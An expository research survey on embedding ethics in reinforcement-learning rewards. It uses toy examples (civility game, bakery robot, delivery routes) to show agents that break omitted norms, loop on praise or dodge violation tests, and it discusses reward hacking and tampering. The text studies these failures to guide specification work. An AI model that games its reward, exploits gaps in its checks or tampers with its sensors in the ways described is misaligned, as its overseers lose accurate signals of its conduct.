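
Under the 2022 penalty rule, two duties that apply at once are enough to make a violation unavoidable, as with the robot that has to help an injured person and raise the alarm.

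The duties need not contradict each other, and a person who did both, one after the other, would do nothing wrong. The recipe's consistency requirements allow such cases.

Under the 2021 definition, where some policy still counts as ethical, the penalties determine which duty comes first. Suppose that a care robot has a duty to help a resident who has fallen, which takes five steps, and a duty to answer its supervisor's call, which takes one. With equal penalties and a discount factor of 0.7, the robot loses 1 if it answers the call first. If it helps the resident first, the call goes unanswered for five steps, which costs

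1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 + 0.24 = 2.77

So the robot takes the call while the resident lies on the floor. In general, equal penalties make an agent do the quickest duty first. If the penalty for each step of leaving the resident there were 5, answering first would incur a penalty of 5 and helping first would still incur 2.77, so the robot would help first.

When two duties take equally long, equal penalties produce a tie. Unless the duties have different praise scores, the individual reward breaks the tie, and the robot starts with whichever duty is more convenient for its own task. The method was meant to put ethics before the task, but here the task determines an ethical choice because the designer's penalties and praise scores don't rank the duties.

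### When good deeds compete

The scores for praiseworthy actions can be wrong even when no norm is violated. Suppose a robot has time to take a piece of litter to the bin or to carry somebody's suitcase up the stairs, but not both. If binning the litter scores 1 and carrying the suitcase scores 0.6, only a policy that bins the litter reaches the best evaluative return. No norm is at stake and an ethical policy exists, so the 2021 and 2022 theorems both apply, and both certify an agent that leaves the person on the stairs. If the designer had swapped the scores, the theorems would certify an agent that carries the suitcase.

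Small errors often don't matter, because the agent's behaviour depends only on how the total rewards rank. A designer who gives carrying the suitcase 0.9 instead of 0.6 gets the same agent. But the totals also depend on how many deeds fit into the available time and when they happen. With a discount factor of 0.7, three minor deeds of 0.5 in a row are worth 0.5 + 0.35 + 0.245, or about 1.1. That is more than one major deed that scores 1, a comparison the designer has probably never thought about.

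The 2022 recipe adds a difficulty by capping scores at 1. In the Civility Game, taking garbage to the bin already scores 1. If the designer later wants to give a higher score for pulling a child out of the road, every existing score has to be lowered.

### Ranking moral values instead of pricing them

A designer may find it easier to say that safety comes before comfort than to say how many bumps are as bad as one collision. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extend the guarantee to several moral values that the designer ranks. Their example is an autonomous vehicle that learns to act in line with safety, achievement and comfort, where achievement stands for the vehicle's own task. They report that the ethical behaviour "differs depending on the ordering between values".

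Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues had set out the method in a 2023 workshop paper, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*. Each moral value gets its own reward, which is positive for praiseworthy actions and negative for blameworthy ones. The values are ranked, and achievement may take any place except the first. A policy is ethical if it has the best possible return on the first moral value, then the best return on the second among the policies that tie on the first, and so on down the list. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way.

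In a finite environment some policy always comes first in such an order, so this version needs no existence condition. The paper proves that suitable positive weights always exist, by the same reasoning as in 2021. With two moral values, the proof makes the weight on the first larger than every ratio of temptation to shortfall. With three or more, it combines the lower-ranked values into a single reward and repeats the step.

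The bakery example no longer causes a breakdown. The certified robot leaves the bread if honesty ranks above generosity and steals three loaves if generosity ranks above honesty. Both rankings come with a proof, so whether the robot behaves ethically depends on having the right ranking.

The authors' toy example has four actions and three moral values. When the third value ranks highest, followed by the first and then the second, action 3 is the best choice and action 1 the worst. Reversing the ranking makes action 1 the best. The weights matter much less than the order. The authors use weights of 10, 1 and 100 for the original ranking, and note that 3, 1 and 4 would also work.

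The workshop paper gives results for the car under one ranking, with safety first, then comfort, then achievement. The car has to reach its destination without running over pedestrians or driving on bumpy ground. A car that maximises achievement alone scores 10 on achievement but gets penalties of 20 and 7.5 on safety and comfort. The ethical car scores 6 on achievement and gets no penalties. Swapping safety and comfort would make no difference in this environment, because one policy avoids both kinds of penalty. Only a ranking that puts achievement above comfort or safety could change what the car does.

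The weights the procedure produces don't measure importance. In the car example, achievement gets a weight of 1 and the other two objectives get 0.75 and 0.55. The paper lists its rewards in the order achievement, comfort, safety, which would give avoiding bumps more weight than avoiding pedestrians, though it isn't consistent about that order. The method chooses the weights that minimise the ethical policy's combined return. Here that return is 6 whatever the other two weights are, because the ethical car collects no penalties, so 0.75 and 0.55 are one of many solutions. On a street where the car had to hit either a bump or a pedestrian, these weights could easily lead to the wrong choice, so the designer would have to compute new ones.

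A ranking can also be wrong, because it allows no trade-offs. If keeping off the playground ranks above keeping off lawns, the delivery robot will cross a thousand lawns to avoid one playground, although with a severity of 5 to 1 it would be better to cross the playground than six or more lawns. Similarly, if every trip carried a tiny risk of hitting somebody, a car that ranked safety first would never leave its parking space, since it can choose a speed of 0, which gives a perfect safety return. The example avoids this only because a policy that drives without collisions exists.

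Combining praise and blame for one moral value in a single reward can also let an agent make up for a violation by collecting enough praise for the same value, a problem that the 2021 definition had removed. This can't happen in the car example, where safety and comfort have only penalties, but a designer who added praise for giving way to pedestrians would have to watch for it.

Correcting a wrong ranking takes little compute because the slow part of the algorithm, computing the convex hull, doesn't depend on the ranking. In a synthetic environment with seven moral values and more than 800,000 states, the hull took about 4.7 hours, while picking the ethical policy and computing the weights took about a hundredth of a second. Designers could therefore compare which policies would count as ethical under several rankings before they commit to one.

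It may also be a mistake to look for a single ranking of values. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a proposal to specify a vehicle's priorities among values along with where and when it may drive itself. Safety might always come before comfort, but saving fuel might matter less than punctuality when the passenger has an important meeting, and more on a leisure trip. Such a vehicle needs a ranking for each context, and each ranking can be wrong.

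### Averages and single episodes

So far the number of violations has been an expected number, which doesn't show how the violations are spread over the episodes unless it is zero. Suppose one agent breaks a norm once in every episode, while another behaves perfectly in nine episodes out of ten and breaks the norm ten times in the other. Both average one violation per episode. Leaving discounting aside, they have the same normative return whatever the penalty is, so the designer cannot favour one over the other by changing the penalty.

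In their Craftax experiments of August 2026, Singh and colleagues tested how much this matters, using three dilemmas in which the agent scores more by doing wrong. In No Killing, a violation is killing a harmless animal, though the agent can get food by farming instead. In Sustainability, each unit of wood beyond the eighth in an episode is a violation. In Proportional Force, a violation is killing a hostile creature that was more than five tiles away. Every violation had a penalty of 10 points before weighting.

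Singh and colleagues compared four training methods. The simplest added the penalty to the game score, and in some versions also ended the episode after one or several violations. The second used a weighted sum of the score and the penalty, with five weights between 0.1 and 10. The third, a Lagrangian method, automatically raised the penalty for a violation when the average number of violations was above a set limit and lowered it when the average was below. The fourth applied the limit within each episode. They did 183 training runs of a billion steps each, with three random seeds for every setting. They then scored all the agents in the same environment, which counted every violation, over about 2,400 episodes for each setting.

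The fourth method counts the game score almost in full, minus a small penalty for each violation, while an episode stays within its violation budget. Once the episode goes over, the score counts for almost nothing. For example, with a budget of one violation and a penalty of 1, two episodes that each have a game score of 34 and contain one violation are each worth about 33 by the published formula. If one episode is clean and the other contains two violations, they are worth 34 and about −2, an average of 16. A weighted sum gives both pairs the same total.

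On No Killing, an agent with no ethical reward scored 37.1 and killed an animal in 95 per cent of episodes. Three of the other agents had similar scores to each other:

| Training method | Mean game score | Episodes with a killing | Episodes with more than one | Mean killings in worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Lagrangian, average budget 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
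| Per-episode budget of 1 | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |

Part of the large gap between the weighted-sum and per-episode methods has nothing to do with spread, because the weighted-sum agent killed more often overall, at 3.0 killings per thousand steps against 1.7. Its weight of 0.1 subtracted 1 point for each killing, while Singh and colleagues put the gain in game score at about 2.5 points, so killing increased its total reward. The Lagrangian agent is a fairer comparison, since its score and its killing rate of 1.6 per thousand steps nearly match those of the per-episode agent. The difference between these two agents is real but small.

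The difference between the agents is much larger on Sustainability. The Lagrangian agent committed more than one violation in 55 per cent of episodes, compared with 10 per cent for the per-episode agent. In their worst tenth of episodes, the agents averaged 3.73 and 1.14 violations respectively. But one of the three seeds collapsed on this dilemma, and all the results come from a single game.

An agent under a per-episode budget needs to know how many violations it has already committed, so Singh and colleagues gave it a running total. They gave the same total to a weighted-sum agent to check whether this information explained the result. That agent averaged 1.12 killings in its worst tenth of episodes, close to the 1.18 of an ordinary weighted-sum agent with a similar score, so the information explained little of the result.

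The differences largely disappeared as the methods were pushed towards zero violations. The strictest weighted sums and the strict per-episode agents both scored about 31. One would expect this from the theorem, since farming lets the agent do well without killing anything. When a policy without violations is available and the weight is large enough, hardly any violations are left to spread.

The per-episode method also requires the designer to choose numbers. Its agent killed an animal in 56 per cent of episodes, against 48 per cent for the Lagrangian agent. Singh and colleagues had set the penalty for a violation within the budget at 1 point, below the 2.5 points gained from it, so that the agent would use its allowance. On Sustainability, where the gain was only about 1.1 points, the agent used much less of its allowance under the same penalty.

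They also tried learning the trade-off instead of stating it. They ranked episodes from other trained agents with a rule of their own, then fitted a function to the ranked episodes. For Proportional Force, none of those episodes contained more than one violation. At the same game score, the fitted function gave an episode with three violations a higher rating (−21.9) than an episode with one (−26.2). The agent trained on it scored about 1.5 points lower and was no safer.

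## What does the agent do about a norm the designer left out?

A larger ethical weight makes up for a penalty that is too small, but not for one that is missing. If the designer forgot a norm, the agent breaks it whenever doing so brings more of the rewards the designer did specify, and the resulting policy still meets the theorem's definition of ethical.

As in the last step of the 2021 proof, policies that count as ethical are ranked only by their individual return. If one of them reaches its goal sooner by breaking an unwritten norm, it ranks above a slower one that keeps the norm, and raising the ethical weight from 1 to 1,000 does not change the margin.

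### Three omissions in the civility game

The returns that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues published in 2021 are enough to show what happens when parts of the specification are missing. The table gives each policy's combined return as a function of the ethical weight w, assuming their three policies are the only candidates.

| What the designer wrote | Unethical | Regimented | Ethical | Certified policy |
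|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm and praise | 4.67 − 10w | 2.27 | 0.59 + 2.4w | Ethical, for w above 0.7 |
| Norm only | 4.67 − 10w | 2.27 | 0.59 | Regimented, for w above 0.24 |
| Praise only | 4.67 | 2.27 | 0.59 + 2.4w | Ethical, for w above 1.7 |
| Neither | 4.67 | 2.27 | 0.59 | Unethical, for every w |

Without the praise for binning, the Regimented and Ethical policies both have normative and evaluative returns of 0, so both count as ethical. The certified agent chooses between them by individual reward and throws the garbage aside.

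Without the norm against hitting, the certified agent still hits nobody, because there is only one piece of garbage and an agent that throws it at somebody can't earn the praise for putting it in the bin. That praise now has to outweigh all 4.08 points that the Unethical policy gains on the task, so the required weight rises to 1.7. If a designer deleted the norm as redundant and kept the old weight of 0.71, the agent would throw garbage at people, since that earns 4.67 and binning earns 2.29.

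If the designer writes neither term, both ethical returns are always 0, so every policy maximizes them. The existence condition then holds, every policy counts as ethical, and the theorem's guarantee covers the fastest policy, which is the violent one.

A missing norm does no harm if another term already rules out the same conduct. That term can be another norm, praise for something incompatible with the misconduct, or the task reward, if the misconduct would slow the agent down. This protection is easy to lose. If the game had a second piece of garbage and no norm against hitting, the agent could bin one piece for the praise and throw the other at whoever was in its way.

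The second piece of garbage also shows a limit of the table, which covers only the three policies that can be optimal under the full specification. Leaving out the norm can make other policies optimal, so a designer who drops or changes a term has to compute the convex hull again.

### A missing norm can restore the guarantee

To earn praise, an agent may also break a norm the designer left out. In one version of the bakery example, the robot has money and buying bread takes one step longer than stealing it. With the norm against theft in place, no ethical policy exists, so the theorem doesn't apply. The robot still buys the bread when the ethical weight is high, because buying three loaves gives an ethical return of 1.073, while stealing three gives only 0.533.

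Suppose the designer forgets the norm against theft. The thieving policy reaches the best evaluative return and breaks no written norm, so it counts as ethical under the definition. The existence condition holds again, and the theorem guarantees that the robot will steal at any large enough weight. Raising the weight can therefore cause harm here, because a robot with a low weight might have hurried past the stall.

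Only the worse specification has a guarantee, even though it leads to theft and the better one leads to honest behaviour. The existence condition is generally easier to meet with fewer norms, because a single policy has to satisfy all of them. Passing the existence test is therefore not a sign that the list of norms is complete.

### Adding a correct norm can cause a new violation

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a clinic by three routes. The cycle lane is the fastest, with an individual return of 10. A short cut through the crowded waiting room has a return of 8, and the pavement has a return of 6. Robots should stay out of both the cycle lane and the waiting room. At first the designer has not written either norm, so the robot uses the cycle lane.

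Cyclists complain, and the designer adds a norm against using the cycle lane, with a penalty of 1 and an ethical weight of 3. The norm is correct, and the robot obeys it.

| Route | No norms | Cycle-lane norm, w = 3 | Both norms, w = 3 | Both norms, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle lane | **10** | 7 | **7** | 5 |
| Waiting room | 8 | **8** | 5 | 3 |
| Pavement | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** |

The robot now drives through the waiting room. If that is worse than annoying cyclists, the new norm has made the robot's behaviour worse. The designer may not notice, because violations of the written norms have fallen to zero and nobody is counting violations of unwritten ones. No value of the ethical weight will make the robot choose the pavement, since the waiting room and the pavement both have an ethical return of 0.

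Adding the second norm fixes this only if the designer also recomputes the weight. At the old weight of 3 the robot goes back to the cycle lane, because both short cuts now have a penalty and the cycle lane is the faster of the two. The weight has to exceed 4 before the robot takes the pavement.

The same thing can happen with any number of norms. Each norm rules out some policies, and the agent moves to the highest-reward policy that remains, which may be harmful. Designers also tend to write norms against misconduct they have seen. The robot never used the waiting room while it was allowed to use the cycle lane, so the designer had no reason to think of a norm about the waiting room.

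### Is an unlisted action permitted or prohibited?

Every formal system of norms needs a rule for the cases it doesn't mention. The 2022 method of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues gives unlisted actions an ethical reward of 0, so it permits them.

For Knoks and Slavkovik, a positive reward marks an action as good, a negative one as bad, and zero as neutral. Right and wrong have no neutral state between them, and they tie rightness to the optimal policy. Driving through the waiting room, with its reward of zero, is therefore neutral when considered alone but right once the certified policy includes it, even though the designer never judged it.

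The rule also affects good deeds that the designer left out. If an elderly man drops his shopping in front of the delivery robot and the designer gave no score for picking things up, the certified robot drives on, because stopping to help would take time and earn it nothing.

The opposite rule would be to penalise every action that the designer hasn't cleared. This would give permissions something to do, since in the 2022 recipe they have no effect on the reward. Suppose the agent in the civility game can also stand still, and the designer clears only standing still and binning. With penalties and praise of size 1, the agent that bins the garbage first takes four uncleared steps, which cost

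1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 = 2.53

The praise on the fifth step is worth only 0.24, and an agent that never moves incurs no ethical penalty. The best normative return requires standing still, while the best evaluative return requires using the bin. No policy achieves both, so no ethical policy exists. The algorithm looks for the highest ethical sum, so it would pick the policy of standing in front of the garbage forever. If the designer had not permitted standing still either, every policy would break some norm at every step, and the strict 2022 definition would again leave no ethical policy.

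The designer can repair this by clearing more actions, but each clearance has to be limited to particular states. Pushing forwards is the same action whether or not somebody is standing there, so clearing it in every state would also clear throwing the garbage at people. An environment with 800,000 states and six actions has 4.8 million state-action pairs, so in practice the designer would clear whole classes of pairs at once, and each class could include cases the designer hadn't thought of.

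The strongest argument for prohibiting by default is that its failures are easy to see. People will notice a robot that stands still all day, but they may not notice one that takes a short cut through a waiting room. However, standing still can also be harmful. Under this rule, a care robot would be penalised for helping a resident who has fallen, and so would leave them on the floor, unless the designer had permitted or required the help. The choice of default should depend on which failure is worse, and it can differ between parts of the same environment. For example, a designer could permit movement by default and prohibit contact with people by default.

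The problem remains when moral values are ranked. In the 2026 extension by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, a moral value missing from the designer's list, such as privacy, is in effect ranked below every listed value and the agent's own task, and it doesn't break ties.

### A theory of objectives that leave things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved general results about incomplete objectives. In its model, a human wants a robot to improve the world, which is described by L attributes that the human cares about. The paper's example is a system that recommends online content, where the attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a function that increases with every attribute.

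The human gives the robot a substitute objective, the *proxy*, that includes only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world in small steps until its proxy score is as close as possible to the maximum.

They prove in their first theorem that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could raise its score by using up what remained of a missing attribute and putting the freed resources into one that the proxy includes.

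The lowest level might still be tolerable, so their second theorem gives two conditions under which the human ends up arbitrarily badly off. First, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states with a utility of at least u must be *compact*, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Second, some unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimising any incomplete proxy then pushes the human's utility below any given level. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it the result would fail for some incomplete proxy.

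Diminishing returns are a common way to meet the first condition. Suppose a delivery service has two attributes, speed and quiet, with speed + quiet ≤ 0, and the human's utility is −e^(−speed) − e^(−quiet). The more there is of either attribute, the less an extra unit of it is worth. The proxy includes only speed.

| Speed | Quiet | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
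| 2 | −2 | −7.5 |
| 4 | −4 | −54.6 |

The human benefits at first, because deliveries were too slow and the streets quieter than they needed to be. After the midpoint, each gain in speed is worth less than the quiet lost to it, and the human's loss has no limit unless there is a minimum level of quiet. A designer who stopped checking after the first improvement would approve of the proxy.

### How far the theory fits the ethical MDP

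In both the first theorem and the three-route example, the agent uses up whatever the objective leaves out when that helps with something the objective includes. But some of the assumptions don't carry over.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot can always raise a mentioned attribute by lowering an unmentioned one. In an MDP, whether the agent can do this depends on the map. The civility agent that learns from praise alone never hits anybody, because hitting somebody doesn't help it use the bin. An omission in an MDP can therefore be harmless even if the agent optimises perfectly. Their first theorem rules this out except where an attribute was already at its minimum.

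The total discounted harm can't be unlimited either, because an MDP with finitely many states and actions has a worst possible step and discounting limits the sum. If the worst step does harm h and the discount factor is 0.7, the total is at most h ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3h. This is little reassurance if h stands for a death, but it means the damage depends on what the agent can do in its environment.

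However, the robot in their model gets worse as it gets closer to the best score on the proxy, and the ethical guarantee concerns the policy that reaches the best score. An agent that has learned badly might never find the route through the waiting room. The theorem's fourth premise, that the agent learns an optimal policy, ensures that the agent finds that route.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study remedies, one of which is to require the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute as it was. Any gain on the proxy is then a real gain for the human, provided that the proxy values the mentioned attributes correctly. This is like prohibiting by default, except that it restricts changes to the state of the world instead of actions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it is hard to achieve when the set of unmentioned attributes is large and unknown. It would also be too strict in the civility game,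 which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe as an ethical adaptation of an earlier test for irreversible side effects. Garbage blocks the agent's way in that game, and an agent that had to leave it in place could not move it aside or take it to the bin.

The other remedy is for the human to revise the proxy at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, the robot might destroy a great deal of something unmentioned for a tiny gain, so the best result the human can guarantee is zero, by switching the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which reduces an unmentioned attribute only to increase a mentioned one. If the human always includes in the proxy the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, small changes are sure to be improvements. If the robot also leaves the unmentioned attributes alone between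 revisions, the process converges to the best possible state, even though each proxy mentions only two attributes.

For the delivery robot, the designer would watch it for a while, add the norm about the waiting room and compute a new weight. The published algorithms for ethical embedding produce one reward and have no step for revising it. A designer could run them again after each revision, but the results of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell hold only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the human to react and doesn't interfere with the revisions.

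### Later work on omitted terms

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions on resources and diminishing returns don't hold in every MDP. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) drop those conditions and call a proxy *unhackable* if a policy change that raises the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that leaves out both the bedroom and the kitchen is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. As a rule of thumb, an omission is safe here if everything left out matters no more, combined, than any single thing that was included. This test is hard to pass for norms. For example, a designer who included a norm against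 queue-jumping but left out one against assault would fail it.

Randomised policies make reward hacking even harder to avoid. Cleaning the attic half the time is worth 0.5 on both the true reward and the proxy that omits the kitchen. Always cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 on the true reward but 0 on the proxy, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues proved that once all randomised policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. For any finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones in a finite MDP, some non-trivial unhackable pair exists.

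The ethical guarantee concerns only the best policy, so it can hold even when the reward is hackable. In the civility game without the norm against hitting, the Unethical policy scores higher than the Regimented one, which makes the reward hackable with respect to the full reward, but the Ethical policy still scores highest above a weight of 1.7. At a weight of 2, the Ethical policy scores 5.39, the Unethical one 4.67 and the Regimented one 2.27, so an agent that failed to learn to use the bin would be drawn towards hitting people. With the norm included, the second-best policy at that weight is the harmless Regimented one. A norm that looks redundant may therefore be worth keeping, in case the agent learns imperfectly.

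Experiments show the same pattern as the speed-and-quiet table. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested a wide range of environments and reward functions and found that optimising an imperfect proxy often raises the true return up to a critical point and then lowers it. This is the Goodhart effect, in which optimising a measure makes it diverge from the thing it stands for.

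Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to specify to be safe from a very capable agent. They measure this in bits of information about the true reward, which the designer can convey through rules or data. Under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe takes an impractically large number of bits. They define catastrophe by comparison with an agent that acts in ignorance, such as an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there. In their model, simple or random behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from competence. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes.

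Their theorem covers *consequentialist* objectives, which depend only on outcomes, as opposed to *deontological* objectives, which depend on the agent's actions themselves. The ethical MDP combines the two. Its norms apply to actions, so the theorem doesn't cover the combined reward as it stands. But the 20 points for reaching the goal depend only on where the agent ends up, so where a norm is missing, no part of the reward depends on how the agent gets there.

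## Can an agent maximise the ethical reward and still defeat its purpose?

Even if a designer writes down every norm and every good deed, the agent can still behave wrongly. The ethical reward depends on a test of what the agent does, and the agent may pass that test in a way the designer didn't intend. This Goodhart effect can appear in both parts of the ethical reward. An agent can collect praise repeatedly for a deed that does good only once, or avoid a penalty by doing something just as harmful that the violation test doesn't detect.

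### The praise loop

Under the 2022 recipe of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, the agent receives the evaluative reward every time it performs a praiseworthy action. This causes no trouble in the published civility game, where garbage in the bin stays there. Suppose, however, that the agent can take the garbage out again, and that taking it out, carrying it and binning it takes three steps. With a discount factor of 0.7, each round is worth 0.7³ = 0.343 times as much as the one before. Counted from the first time the agent uses the bin, the praise adds up to

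1 + 0.343 + 0.118 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.343) = 1.52

An agent that bins the garbage once and goes to work earns an evaluative reward of 1, while one that empties and refills the bin forever earns more. An ethical policy must reach the best attainable evaluative return, so only the looping agent counts as ethical. It also breaks no norm, so the existence condition holds, and by the theorem some weight makes the agent loop regardless of the effect on its task.

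That weight follows from the timing of the 2021 game with rewards of size 1. Binning once gives an individual return of 0.59 and an ethical return of 0.24. Looping gives an individual return of −3.33, because the agent loses 1 at every step and never arrives, and an ethical return of 0.365.

| Ethical weight | Regimented | Bins once | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **2.27** | 1.79 | −1.51 |
| 7.1 | 2.27 | **2.29** | −0.74 |
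| 20 | 2.27 | **5.39** | 3.98 |
| 40 | 2.27 | 10.19 | **11.28** |

With an ethical weight between 7 and about 31.3, the agent bins the garbage and goes to work, as the designer intended. But the published algorithm looks for the policy with the highest ethical return, which is a loop in which the agent never leaves the bin, and sets the weight just above 31.3 so that the agent follows it. This behaviour would come with a proof. The old weight of 7.1 would still produce the intended behaviour, but without a proof.

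A discount factor closer to 1 makes this worse. At 0.99, the loop earns 33.7 times as much praise as binning once, and the agent starts looping at a weight of about 3.6. But a discount factor close to 1 also keeps late penalties from shrinking.

Agents have learned loops like this in practice. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 report by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same problem in robot soccer, where repeated bonuses for getting the ball can exceed the reward for scoring.

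### Repairing the praise

The obvious fix is a norm against taking garbage out of bins. Giving that action a score of −1 would not be enough, since negative scores don't affect the reward. With a penalty of 1 for breaking the norm, each extra round incurs that penalty and brings praise worth only 0.49 two steps later, so the agent bins the garbage once. However, looping still gives the highest evaluative return, so no policy can both follow the norm and maximise that return. This means that no ethical policy exists and the guarantee no longer applies, although the agent behaves correctly.

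Another repair is to praise each deed only once, which requires the state to record whether the agent has already received the praise. A second round then earns nothing, binning once counts as ethical again, and the required weight goes back to 7. However, each item that needs a record doubles the number of states, so ten pieces of garbage multiply it by 1,024.

The designer also has to decide what counts as the same deed. If picking up any garbage counts as one deed in the record, the agent has no reason to pick up a piece that somebody drops later. If each piece counts separately, an agent that can tip a bag of rubbish onto the pavement can keep creating new pieces to pick up for more reward.

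The designer could instead reward the result, for example by giving the agent 0.3 for every step during which the garbage is in the bin. If the garbage stays there for good, this adds up to 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 1, while an agent that keeps taking it out collects only about 0.46, so it no longer gains by repeating the loop.

But the civility game ends when the agent arrives, and so do the rewards. An agent that leaves immediately collects 0.3, and one that stands beside the bin forever collects 1. At a weight above about 33, standing there is the best policy. The designer can fix this by giving the agent the remaining reward on arrival, so that it loses nothing by leaving. Rewarding results also departs from the 2022 recipe, which scores actions, and it gives the same reward for a clean street however the street became clean.

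### Why potential-based shaping cannot supply the incentive

Reinforcement learning has a well-known cure for reward loops. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied *shaping* rewards, which are extra rewards that a designer adds to help an agent learn faster. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward when the agent moves from s to the next state s′:

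F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. Over a whole walk that starts in s₀, the extra rewards are

(γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ·(γ·Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²·(γ·Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

In the sum of shaping rewards, every term except −Φ(s₀) cancels with a neighbour or is discounted to zero. The agent's policy does not affect the start state s₀, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return and leaves their ranking unchanged.

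Klassen's slides illustrate this with a small undiscounted problem in which each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. An agent that moves forward and back gains 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 each time and can repeat this forever. If the designer uses potentials instead, the step back loses an extra 3, so the same movement loses 2.

Shaping removes the praise loop, but it also cancels the praise for binning the garbage. Suppose the potential is 1 when the garbage is in the bin and 0 otherwise, including at the end of the game. With a discount factor of 0.7, binning the garbage earns a shaping reward of 0.7. On the next step the agent either takes the garbage out or reaches its goal, and both moves earn −1, which is discounted to −0.7. The agent's total discounted shaping reward is therefore 0 whether it loops, bins once or never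 touches the bin. The Unethical policy still comes out ahead because its individual reward is higher, however large the weight on the shaping reward.

An ethical reward has to change which policy is best, because without it the best policy is to throw garbage at people. Potential-based shaping never changes which policy is best, so it cannot make the agent ethical. The same is true of any other shaping formula that avoids loops and leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. Slides from Brown University note that a generalisation of the no-loop condition is both sufficient and necessary for leaving the best policy unchanged.

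Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates during learning as an agent that starts with different estimates of the return from each action. Shaping therefore affects how quickly the agent learns but not what it eventually settles on. A designer could still add a potential based on the distance to the bin to help the agent find the certified policy sooner, and the proof for that policy would still hold.

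### Conduct that the violation test misses

With norms, the agent instead gains by avoiding the penalty. Suppose the agent in the civility game can also throw the garbage into the cell that the other agent is about to enter, so that the other agent trips over it a step later. If this takes no longer than hitting, the agent's individual return is 4.67, and the test for hitting detects no violation. This policy beats the harmless Regimented policy at every weight. Praise for using the bin can still make using it the better choice, but with rewards of size 1 this requires a weight above 17. On a street without a bin, nothing outweighs the gain from tripping the other agent.

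The arithmetic is the same as when the designer leaves out a norm, but the mistake is harder to notice because the specification contains a norm against hurting people with garbage and the agent has no recorded violations of it.

The 2022 test for obligations also has a gap. It applies only in states where the obliged action is available, so the agent can avoid the penalty by staying out of them. Suppose a care robot is obliged to help residents who have fallen, but can only help someone in the same room. A resident has fallen in the lounge. Going through the lounge takes four steps, plus five to help the resident, while going round by the corridor takes six. Both routes have a normative return of 0. The recipe allows an obliged action to have a praise score of zero. If it does, both routes count as ethical, and the certified robot takes the corridor because it is quicker.

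A positive score for helping would solve this, because the robot would miss that score by taking the corridor. But it would also receive a higher score on days when more residents fell, so the designer would need to make sure that the robot could not cause falls.

A designer could catch more harmful conduct with a broader test, such as penalising the agent for leaving garbage within two cells of anybody, which would cover the tripping trick. But this test would also penalise an agent that pushes the garbage harmlessly aside on a busy street. If the street is busy enough, every policy breaks the norm and no ethical policy exists under the 2022 definition. Any violation test needs a boundary, and the agent gains most from harmful conduct just outside it.

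Human judges can be fooled in the same way. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which produced misleading rewards. Jan Leike and colleagues (2018) distinguished such gaming from *tampering*, where the agent corrupts the process that produces the reward, for example its sensors. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the distinction somewhat imprecise. In the small ethical MDPs, the reward is a fixed function of state and action, so the agent can tamper with it only if the designer has modelled a way to do so.

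### Rewards that almost agree

By Skalse and colleagues' very strict standard, a proxy reward is safe to optimise only if a higher proxy return never comes with a lower true return. The three-room cleaning robot shows how easily a proxy can fail this standard. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that gives 1 point for each room is safe. If the third room is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the first two rooms earns more points than cleaning only the third (2 against 1), while the owner values the third room more (3 against 2.5). The 2022 recipe makes the same simplification as this proxy when it gives every violation a penalty of 1.

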